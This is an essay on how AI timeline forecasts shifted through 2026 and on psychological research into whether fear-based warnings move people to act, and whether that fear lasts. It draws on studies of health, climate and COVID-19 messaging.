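The forecasts have moved a lot since Valentine wrote. *AI 2027* was drafted by December 2024 and then edited for months, and by the middle of 2025 Kokotajlo's own timelines had lengthened by about a year. Someone discussing the change wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see timelines lengthening again, after the years from 2020 to 2024. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it to take longer still, because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

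Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracked several people with good records and found that during 2025 only one of them, Benjamin Todd, had moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier. The post notes that this should bother a careful reasoner, because someone who can predict which way they will revise a forecast should have revised it already.

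Forecasts that move earlier as well as later aren't simply being postponed, but that doesn't show that the forecasters have good judgement. One forecaster, who made the visualization, treated other people's revisions as a reason to revise too. That is reasonable for one person, but it means that ten forecasters who revise in the same direction may not have reached their conclusions independently.

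A long record of postponement also doesn't show that something will never happen. One commenter recalled that Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, had spent years delaying a planned switch to a system called proof of stake. In June 2022 the commenter's brother bet that it would take at least another two years, but the switch happened that September.

The jump in November 2026 surprised the people who made it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and that better methods and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's report led them to conclude that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

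Lifland and colleagues wrote up the new forecast quickly because they thought it was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on METR's study of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures, so they don't confirm each other as much as they seem to. The forecasters also reached no firm conclusion about why their model had gone wrong, and after being surprised in one direction in August, they could next be surprised in the other.

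A panel of outsiders gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Someone who trusts those dates has little reason to scare people about AI doom next year.

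There are reasons to give the panel's forecast less weight, though. The panel answered before METR's report, and its milestone is broader than the automation of AI research. The superforecasters were also more bullish than the experts about a nearer milestone. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but a reader who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have been fairly accurate.

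We can also infer little about the next year or two from a median of 2047. A forecaster can think AI will probably take decades and still see a few per cent chance of it arriving almost immediately, and that small chance matters in this argument.

Informed people can disagree less than their forecast dates suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure was high enough for the world to need a sensible plan. Neither figure is a chance of doom, and the two also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people.

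Paul Christiano came closest to meeting Valentine's condition. He runs the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November, he said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described the lectures as a three-year alarm bell. A few days later, as Patel (2026) records in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of takeover in the coming year at more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if companies went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

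Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano was careful to stress how uncertain the timing is. Christiano's warning also had a specific purpose. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment were ready, and he put the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if they press ahead as fast as they can.

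A 10% chance falls well short of Valentine's condition that people be "pretty confident" of doom within a year. But it is close to the 13% break-even point in the illustrative example, so small changes in the assumptions would determine whether alarm helped. A reader who averaged Christiano's estimate with that of someone who saw almost no risk next year would arrive at about 5%, where alarm does more harm than good in the example. A reader who expected companies to race ahead without precautions might well be above 13%.

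Valentine's bar may be too high. Suppose "pretty confident" means 80%. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, 80% is the right threshold only if alarm cuts the risk from imminent doom by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or if a false alarm raises the risk from later dangers by about 27 percentage points. Valentine might accept the first condition, given his doubts about what frightening people has achieved. But if alarm does that little good, being surer of doom would hardly make it more useful, and it is hard to see why he would allow it even in the last year. His bar makes more sense as a rule for a community that will face this choice many times.

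It may also be a standard that nobody can meet in time. If Yudkowsky is right that the signs of AGI will remain disputable almost until the end, people will not become confident a year ahead. The evidence in November 2026 fits that expectation, because it persuaded one team of forecasters that the decisive year was about to start, while other well-informed people put the chance at one in five.

Valentine's concession was about freaking people out, but Christiano's warning doesn't depend on that. Christiano gave a probability, said how unsure he was, and asked companies to do something they can do. People can act on a warning of a 10% risk without anyone deciding that the public ought to be terrified, much as an airline would ground a plane with a far smaller chance of crashing.

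The public may not hear it that way. Valentine thought most people can't do much with a 10% chance of something terrible, and decide either that it won't happen, because 10% is small, or that it will, because the outcome is so serious. The title of Patel's interview gave no probability: "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government."

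## Whether fear moves people to act

For about seventy years, psychologists have tested whether frightening messages make people act. They have mostly studied messages about people's own health, such as warnings to quit smoking or get vaccinated, so applying their results to AI requires some care. But they have run enough experiments to show that fear neither always works nor always backfires.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

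The best-known theory of when fear moves people to act is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies it to drivers who use their phones while driving.

The driver first judges the threat, meaning how bad a crash would be (severity) and how likely they are to have one (susceptibility). If either seems small, they ignore the message. If they feel threatened, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether putting the phone away would prevent a crash (response efficacy) and whether they can do it (self-efficacy). A driver who believes both puts the phone away, which Witte calls danger control. A driver who doubts either one is still afraid, and may relieve the fear without reducing the danger, perhaps by deciding that they can text safely. Witte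 calls this fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists other forms of it, including avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing the danger down.

Fear control resembles the numbness that Sandman and Valenti saw in people who did nothing about nuclear weapons. Witte's model also predicts that people will go numb if they believe the warning but see nothing worth doing about it. The occupants of Valentine's sinking house are in that position.

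Under this model, a campaigner who moves the forecast of doom from ten years away to one could make the public more frightened but less likely to act. A shorter timeline makes the threat feel greater, because a listener is more likely to be alive for a disaster next year than for one in 2070. But it also leaves less time for a law or treaty to work, which weakens response efficacy.

The directors of an AI company are an exception, because they can act at once. Witte's model predicts that a frightening one-year forecast would work better on them than on a voter whose next national election is two years away.

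### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a message designed to frighten them, and another saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers then compared the two groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, the frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This measure, called *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A random person from the group that saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Dolores Albarracín, one of the reviewers, called the effect small and said fear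 appeals were not a panacea, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

A small effect can still matter to a campaign. Suppose 1% of the people who hear about AI would write to their representative without being frightened. An effect of 0.29 would raise that to about 1.7%, so a campaign that reached a million people would produce nearly 7,000 extra letters. This assumes that fear increases letter-writing about AI as much as it increased the average outcome in these experiments, which is doubtful.

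Messages that included an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). The difference was the same between messages that asked people to do something once and messages that asked them to keep doing it (again 0.43 against 0.21). This suggests that such messages may be better at getting people to sign a petition than to join a movement.

Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to help beyond a certain point. Researchers compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples, and the average difference was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results varied enormously, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that someone who has said AI could kill everyone gains little by describing how people would die.

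The results also cast doubt on Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation, based on terror management theory, that warnings of extinction do badly because they remind people of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from that theory and confirmed none. Messages that mentioned death generally worked about as well as messages that didn't. The possible exception was 18 samples in which the message also asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. The average effect there was −0.11, though it could easily have been zero. AI researchers who are proud of their work might react like the people in those samples.

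Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and found a similar average effect of 0.31. They also separated two kinds of statement about efficacy that many earlier reviewers had combined. Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages with no such statement. Telling people that they were able to carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without).

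If that is right, campaigners shouldn't put most of their effort into making action easy. Most people believe they could write a letter about AI of the kind PauseAI's guide suggests, but they may well doubt that it would change anything, and that doubt seems to be what matters.

The finding about self-efficacy is less secure than the one about response efficacy, because only one of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín used had varied self-efficacy separately. They also cite a 2014 review by Sheeran and colleagues of interventions that had changed people's beliefs. The effect was 0.38 when people came to believe more strongly that the action worked, and 0.98 when they also became more confident that they could do it. Perhaps confidence matters, but a sentence in a leaflet rarely increases it.

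Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had been more sceptical in 2013. They thought a fair test of the theory had to vary both the threat and people's efficacy, and measure what people did rather than what they intended. In the very few experiments that met this standard, threatening people changed their behaviour only when efficacy was high.

| Review | Outcomes counted | Evidence | Effect of fear appeals (*d*) | Role of efficacy |
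|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | Behaviour | 6 comparisons | 0.31 when efficacy was high | Fear worked only when efficacy was high |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions and behaviour | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | 0.35 if the message said the action works, 0.18 if it didn't address this |

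### Why the reviewers disagree

The reviewers disagree mostly about which experiments to count. Peters and his colleagues excluded nearly every experiment that couldn't test the theory directly, which left them with clean but very limited evidence. Tannenbaum and colleagues kept far more, but many of those experiments didn't vary efficacy, so they had to compare messages that may also have differed in other ways.

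Single experiments in this field are a poor guide. Tannenbaum and colleagues list a 2009 experiment in which Wong and Cappella showed smokers a frightening message. It had no effect on their intentions when paired with a weak efficacy message (−0.01), but a large one when paired with a strong efficacy message (0.81), as Witte would predict. In a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, however, the frightening message had its largest effect with no efficacy statement (1.42). Because results vary this much, an average of six comparisons depends heavily on which ones are included.

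The outcome a study measures matters too, because someone who intends to get vaccinated may never do it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, in which frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. In it, Sato and Takasaki found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people had the vaccine.

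Research on driving also suggests that campaigners can't assume a frightened audience will act. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening messages had a large effect on how afraid people felt. But Tannenbaum and colleagues' average effect for driving safety was only 0.11, and the true effect could be zero.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from fear. Researchers measured people's fear in only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples. A message about lung cancer also gives people information, and may make them disgusted or angry. Since many of the comparison groups saw a neutral message or none, some of the 0.29 effect may come from learning about the danger. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence for fear appeals than they first appear, and some evidence for plain warnings. If Soares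 calmly told an audience that AI would probably kill them, a reviewer might well count his talk as a fear appeal.

Both camps expect fear to have at best a small effect on people who doubt that they can escape the danger, but they disagree about whether it does a little good, nothing, or some harm. Tannenbaum and colleagues reported no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, and they took the effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements as evidence against the view that such messages do harm.

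But people may already believe they can do something effective, even if a message doesn't say so. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung, for example, knows that quitting would help. Bigsby and Albarracín note that, in Witte's theory, people who get no information about efficacy rely on their experience and earlier beliefs. Nobody has experience of stopping a superintelligence, so an AI warning that offers no remedy might have a smaller effect than 0.21.

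A closer match would be a message that tells people the remedy doesn't work. In one such experiment, people read that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 17 comparisons of this kind, probably because researchers consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves. These messages didn't clearly backfire either, but there were too few comparisons for a firm conclusion.

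### From vaccination to AI policy

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed were about health. Of the topics they covered, environmental problems are probably the closest to AI, since one person's efforts hardly affect the outcome. The average effect of messages about those problems was only 0.06. With that effect, the campaign that reached a million people would get about 1,100 extra letters instead of nearly 7,000. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figure for environmental and social topics was 0.24, possibly higher because they also counted attitudes. Both figures come from few samples.

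The audiences also differed from the general public. More than half of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples were university students, and the average age was about 23. The effect was 0.34 among students and 0.14 in samples from the general population, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects might be equal.

The bigger difficulty is that a vaccine protects the person who gets it whatever other people do, while a letter about AI protects its writer only if many others also write, officials respond, and the resulting rules restrain companies at home and abroad. Each of these conditions is a separate reason to doubt that the letter will work. Witte's model has no obvious place for whether other people write, which may affect the outcome more than one writer's confidence.

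A campaigner can answer some of these doubts by explaining how many signatures a bill needs or what an earlier campaign achieved, but the answer has to be true. Someone who thinks that nobody knows how to survive superintelligence can't honestly tell people that the recommended action works, even though that assurance seems to be what makes fear appeals effective. They could say that a halt would work if governments agreed to one and that public pressure makes agreement more likely, but this is a weaker assurance than a doctor can give about a tetanus vaccine.

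A political campaign, such as Caldicott's against nuclear weapons, has an advantage over a health campaign because it doesn't need to move everyone. An average effect of 0.06 could mean that everyone in the audience moved very slightly, or that a few people changed their lives and most didn't move at all. The difference hardly matters for vaccination, but in a political movement those few may do most of the movement's work, and the published averages don't show whether fear produces them.

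Asking for a change in policy may also annoy people less than asking them to change their own habits. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) describes an online experiment in which messages aimed at individuals produced more reactance than messages about policy. Reactance is the resentment people feel when somebody seems to be limiting their freedom. More threatening messages made people more afraid but didn't detectably change the difference in reactance between the two kinds of appeal. Campaigners who want governments to restrain AI companies aren't asking most listeners to give anything up, so they have less reason to expect this resentment.

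### Fear and anger

Fear may be less effective than anger at getting people to take part in politics. In 2011 Nicholas Valentino, Ted Brader and colleagues compared how anger, anxiety and enthusiasm affect political participation, using a randomised experiment, a national survey from 2008 and American election surveys from 1980 to 2004. In all three, anger stood out as the mobilising emotion. Similarly, in research on climate change, Stollberg and Jonas (2021) link fear to environmentally friendly behaviour in general, but anger and guilt to joining protests.

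One explanation is that people tend to get angry when they think somebody is to blame and can be made to stop, and afraid when they don't know what will happen or whether they can control it. If so, angry people are more likely than frightened people to believe they can make a difference. This would also explain why Sandman and Valenti found anger more useful to activists, and part of anger's apparent effect may come from the belief that protest could succeed.

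The same facts about AI can produce fear or anger. A campaigner who says that a superintelligence may arrive next year and kill everyone makes it sound like a natural disaster. One who says that a few companies are gambling with other people's lives gives people somebody to oppose. On this evidence, the second message should bring more people to a protest. But it is unfair to employees who joined a company because they feared what others would build.

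Fear could still be useful at the start. People who see no danger have no reason to be angry with the companies creating it. Surveys have also found that people who are more anxious about climate change are more likely to be activists. But activists spend a lot of time reading about climate change, so their activism may have caused some of the anxiety.

### Sharing the warning and doing the work

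The largest experiment on gloomy messages suggests that they are better at getting people to share information than at getting them to make an effort. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and many colleagues published a test of eleven brief climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention gave people frightening facts about climate change to provoke negative emotions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a dull number-checking task that earned donations for planting trees.

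The gloomy message increased sharing more than any other intervention, by about 12%. But no intervention increased the effort people put into the tree-planting task, and several, including the gloomy message, reduced it. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but by only 2.6%.

This fits Valentine's complaint that the AI-risk community frightened people into helping to frighten more people. A campaign may look successful because its warning spreads widely online, even if nobody who shares it does anything else. Sharing can still help, since the warning might reach an official or a future activist. But campaigners can count shares far more easily than effort, so they may overestimate how well fear is working.

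The tree-planting result is weaker evidence about politics, because the task was checking numbers on a screen, which is tedious and done alone, unlike attending a protest with friends. People who had just finished a demanding intervention may also have had less patience left for the task. Policy support is closer to what AI campaigners want, and the gloomy message did little to increase it.

### A talk at Harvard

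*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is one of the few studies of a live audience hearing the case for AI doom. It compares the answers that 89 people gave to the same survey before and after a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

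Survey respondents estimated twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved only from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

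Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values, but this is a guess because only two experts changed their minds.

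The people who attended were already unusually worried. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. About half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and no comparison group heard a different talk. After an hour of discussion about extinction, people may also have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

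The study is fair evidence that a candid talk can raise interested newcomers' estimates of the danger, at least for the evening. It is hardly evidence about fear, because Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether anyone was afraid. In Witte's terms, they measured how listeners judged the threat but not whether listeners thought they could do anything about it. They also didn't check whether anyone later wrote to a politician, gave money or joined a campaign.

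Organisers of a similar event could find out more with little effort. They could give everyone the same frightening talk, tell a randomly chosen half of the audience what a letter to their representative might achieve, and count the letters each half sends.

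## Whether fear lasts

The Harvard study measured what people thought on one evening, whereas Valentine's claim was about years. He expected people who stay scared for that long to go numb and adjust, which could mean that they stop feeling afraid, stop believing in the danger, or stop doing anything about it. These needn't happen together. Someone who no longer fears fires may still test the smoke alarm every month. A campaign can likewise survive the loss of fear if people still believe in the danger and act on it.

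Belief can also come years before fear. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* recounts how its writer found Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "List of Lethalities" intellectually convincing and was freaked out by it. But the writer did little about the danger, which didn't feel very real until the Hugging Face incident.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test than single accounts like this one, because much of the world heard frightening news about the same danger for months while researchers tracked what people said and did.

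### Anxious words on Twitter

In *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021) tested whether frightening news lost its effect as deaths mounted. They collected about 1.4 million American tweets from January to early December 2020 and sampled 1,465 that linked to a news article about the pandemic. A computer program then scored each article, and the tweet that shared it, by the percentage of its words that were anxiety words, such as "risk" and "worried".

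People were more likely to use anxiety words in a tweet when the article they shared contained more of them. Each extra percentage point of anxiety words in the article multiplied the odds by 2.65. But once the American death toll passed about 133,000, the odds that a tweet contained any anxiety words were roughly 60% lower than early in the year. The articles people shared also became less anxious as the toll rose.

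Stevens and colleagues' finding that anxious language became less common is more secure than their conclusion that the news had apparently lost its ability to make readers anxious, which their figures don't establish. If readers had become numb to frightening articles, the link between anxious language in an article and in the tweet should have weakened. The study tested for this in six ways, and none of the results was statistically significant, though one came close. In two of the tests, the link looked slightly stronger later in the year.

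That could have happened without numbness. The study used the total number of deaths so far, which keeps rising even when daily deaths fall. Some people may have calmed down because the immediate danger had shrunk.

The tweets are even weaker evidence about behaviour. A person's tone when writing about the virus may not match the risks they take, and the study didn't follow the same people through the year or check what any of them did. Even so, UC Davis' press release, *People Becoming Desensitized to COVID-19 Illnesses, Death, Research Suggests*, linked the calmer tweets to a rise in risk-taking.

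### Costly precautions and cheap ones

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) did look at behaviour, using 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and mobile-phone data from 124. The analysis allowed for how strict each government's rules were at the time, so a fall means people did less than the rules alone would predict. The table shows the change in people's reported precautions, on a five-point scale, since the first month of restrictions.

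| Precaution | After 150–180 days | After 210–240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

People kept their distance less and less for about six months, then slightly more. Meanwhile, they wore masks more and more. At the low point, they reported only about 15% less distancing than at the start. The phone data followed the same pattern, and about 44% of the initial effect on time spent at home wore off. The two percentages come from different scales, so they aren't directly comparable.

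Petherick and colleagues had expected all the protective behaviours to decline steadily. They suggest that distancing declined because it gets harder to bear the longer it lasts, whereas wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit. Masks had also been scarce in some countries at first, and official advice about them became clearer, so habit probably doesn't explain the whole increase in mask wearing.

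Distancing may also have declined for reasons other than fatigue. People may have changed their minds about how risky it was to go out. Some needed to earn money, but that can't be the main reason, because distancing fell further in rich countries than in poor ones. It also fell further in countries where people tend to distrust one another. In those countries, visits to shops and places of recreation rose to as much as 24 percentage points above their initial level, compared with 15 in more trusting countries. Trust in institutions made almost no difference. Perhaps people stop making a sacrifice sooner when they suspect that others already have. An AI company that slows down voluntarily would suspect the same of its competitors.

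Studies of single places mostly agree that people's precautions declined unevenly, if at all. In Hong Kong, *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* compared 765 people in March 2020 with 651 in December and found that hygiene measures remained common while distancing declined, even though cases and deaths were rising. Michie and West (2020), in *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19*, saw no downward trend in Britain by October 2020 that they would call fatigue. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* used Dutch surveys of 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, but their adherence was mostly stable.

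Fatigue seems to be a real state of mind. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* defines it as a growing weariness and loss of motivation to follow health advice, including advice to stay informed. In Danish and German surveys, people with more fatigue reported following the advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, inducing the loss of motivation made participants less willing to take precautions, which suggests that the people surveyed were not just making excuses for what they had already stopped doing. The experiment measured only intentions.

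According to *Korean and Chinese citizens’ pandemic fatigue and related factors*, people in China and South Korea who were asked about fatigue were most likely to say that they were sick of hearing about COVID-19, tired of media discussion of it, or keen to change the subject. This is a difficulty for AI campaigners, because they mostly produce warnings.

If action against AI follows the same pattern, supporters will keep up whatever is easy and habitual. A monthly donation continues without further effort, but each protest takes up another Saturday. Governments enforced many COVID rules, though, and people could see others dying of the disease. AI campaigners have neither advantage, so action on AI might fade faster.

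### Getting used to strange weather

A danger can also grow slowly enough that people stop remarking on it. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used 2.18 billion tweets sent from known places in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared how often people in each county mentioned the weather against that week's temperature and the temperatures of the previous 15 years.

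People commented more on the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. But after about five years of the same unusual cold, they no longer remarked on it. Comments on humid heat faded sooner, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

People might have learned to cope with the new temperatures, or they might only have stopped being surprised by them. To find out, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped talking about the temperatures.

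The researchers then applied this shifting standard to a century of severe projected warming. Judged against the years just before it, about one year in four would seem cooler than expected.

The study measured comments, and someone who no longer mentions a hot week may still be very worried about the climate. It also compared places with different histories over less than three years, instead of following the same people for fifteen years. But it gives a plausible account of how a public could stay calm through a large change. If people compare each new AI model with those of the last few years, steady progress may never alarm them.

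If doom were two years away and people took five years to get used to AI, as they did with the weather, they would hardly have begun by then. But they may well get used to a chatbot much faster, since they can use it every day.

### Whether a new worry displaces an old one

People might also stop worrying about AI because something else frightens them more. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat leaves less worry for the others. Concern about climate change weakened after the 2008 recession, which is some evidence for this idea.

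Worry about climate change mostly held up during COVID-19, which was a much harder test. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked people's reactions to various threats in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it any less. *Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2023) compared people's answers to a long-running survey before and after Chancellor Angela Merkel's address to the German nation on 18 March 2020. It found no drop in environmental concern and some signs of an increase.

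*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was stayed the same, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Over the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

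So a campaign that disappears from the news during a war or a recession may still have most of its worried supporters when the crisis ends. But Moore and colleagues point out that governments tend to change policy during short periods when the public is paying attention, and worried people put little pressure on governments while their attention is elsewhere.

Fear of AI may also be easier to displace than fear of climate change was. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, and fewer people have feared AI for that long. But beliefs that survive a pandemic may be as hard to strengthen with more alarm as they are to displace. People who had heard about the youth climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests or the Australian wildfires showed no detectable difference from others in how much their views of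 the danger changed.

### Adjustment as the aim

Peter Sandman warned activists in 1986 against frightening people who were already numb. He later argued that a scare does people good, and that they ought to calm down afterwards. In *Adjustment Reactions* (2005), he writes that when people first learn of a serious risk, they pause, follow the news obsessively, imagine the disaster happening to them, and take precautions they don't yet need. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, some people stopped flying for a while.

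Psychiatrists call this an adjustment reaction. Sandman regards it as a small over-reaction, excessive mainly because it comes early, and thinks it is useful for the same reason. People get used to the idea of the danger and start working out what they would do while there is still time to make mistakes. He believes that people who have rehearsed like this are less likely to over-react to a real crisis, and quicker to notice when a threatened crisis hasn't happened.

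Sandman and Lanard (2003), in *Fear of Fear*, agree with Valentine that nobody can sustain the fear of an emergency. But they say this fear need not end in apathy, and usually settles into a "new normal" in which people live much as before but stay more watchful. They think officials waste the opportunity by calling frightened people irrational, or by waiting until everyone has calmed down and then not wanting to disturb them. Sandman would have officials tell frightened people that they have reacted a little early, suggest better precautions, and admit that nobody knows whether things will get worse.

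Their examples include Jeff Engel, North Carolina's state epidemiologist. In 2003 he told reporters that fear was appropriate when a mosquito could kill you, and the local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent.

These claims come from long experience of advising officials, and neither article tests them. They would also be hard to disprove, because Sandman and Lanard admit that many people become too complacent after a scare. A calm public might have reached the new normal or might have forgotten the danger, and the way to tell is to check whether people are still taking precautions. By that standard, evidence from the pandemic supports them on masks but much less on distancing. They also argue that different causes compete for a fairly constant amount of fear in most people, but the COVID surveys suggest that causes compete for attention instead.

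To apply the idea to AI, people need something to rehearse. Engel's listeners could buy repellent, but someone who has just heard that AI may take over the world has nothing like that to buy. Institutions have more to rehearse. A government could decide who has the authority to stop a training run and how inspectors would check that it had stopped, and a company could practise shutting down a model that its staff depend on. The time to start would be the weeks after an event like the Hugging Face incident, while people are paying attention. This holds whether doom is one year away or fifteen, though with one year left there would be little time to lose while the public only watched the news.

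Sandman's account fits newcomers better than it fits Valentine's old colleagues. People who have heard for twenty years that the end is near had their first reaction long ago, and Sandman gives no reason to think that frightening them again would produce another useful one.

### People who live with the fear

Evidence about how those people are doing is almost entirely anecdotal. One person commenting on *Consider chilling out in 2028* wrote that it had taken them about a decade to get through their despair at learning about threats to humanity's survival. AI wasn't the only cause, since they also despaired at failing to meet moral obligations they had set themselves. They now considered themselves happier, more productive and better able to concentrate on solving problems. Sandman would presumably call this a successful adjustment, but he had a much shorter one in mind, and a decade is too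 long for someone who expects doom within three years.

The commenter who had worked as hard as they could since 2015 had sometimes been depressed or burned out too. They blamed this mostly on where they worked at the time or on their own psychological mistakes, and said it had little to do with timelines.

Another commenter described a state close to numbness. They expected any superintelligence to make all the important decisions, dismissed the hope of aligning one, and were "resigned" to this. But they still believed in the danger, were still trying to explain it to others, and refused to do work that would make AI more capable.

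Fear can also return. By about 2018, someone who had been thinking about superintelligence since the early 2000s had stopped expecting it on their original schedule, because nothing like ChatGPT existed. They became nervous again after GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and returned to their old forecast after a later version. If this is typical, people who have calmed down may still respond to new evidence, unlike people who have gone numb.

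The commenter who had warned hard workers about burnout also insisted that anyone working 70 hours a week gets worse results after about twelve weeks, and said that strong research supported this. Another had worked that way for much longer without trouble and asked to see the research. A third thought the evidence justified only a weak assumption that personal experience could easily overturn, but would still bet against organisations that encourage people to work more than about 60 hours a week. Nobody in the exchange had figures for people working on AI risk.

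No published survey seems to have tracked distress or burnout among AI safety workers over several years, or compared these workers with people in equally demanding jobs. Valentine's claim about exhaustion is therefore untested in the community he was describing, and his critics have little evidence against it except that they themselves are in good spirits.

The questionnaires and heart-rate monitors proposed in the thread would be a start. A standard mood inventory, a fixed set of questions that researchers have already asked large numbers of people, would show whether those who fear AI doom are unhappier than the public. It couldn't show that AI had made them unhappier, because gloomy people may find predictions of doom easier to believe. To find out whether it had, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they became convinced, and keep questioning those who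 later left the field. They would also need to ask separately how afraid people felt, how likely they thought doom was, and what they were doing about it.

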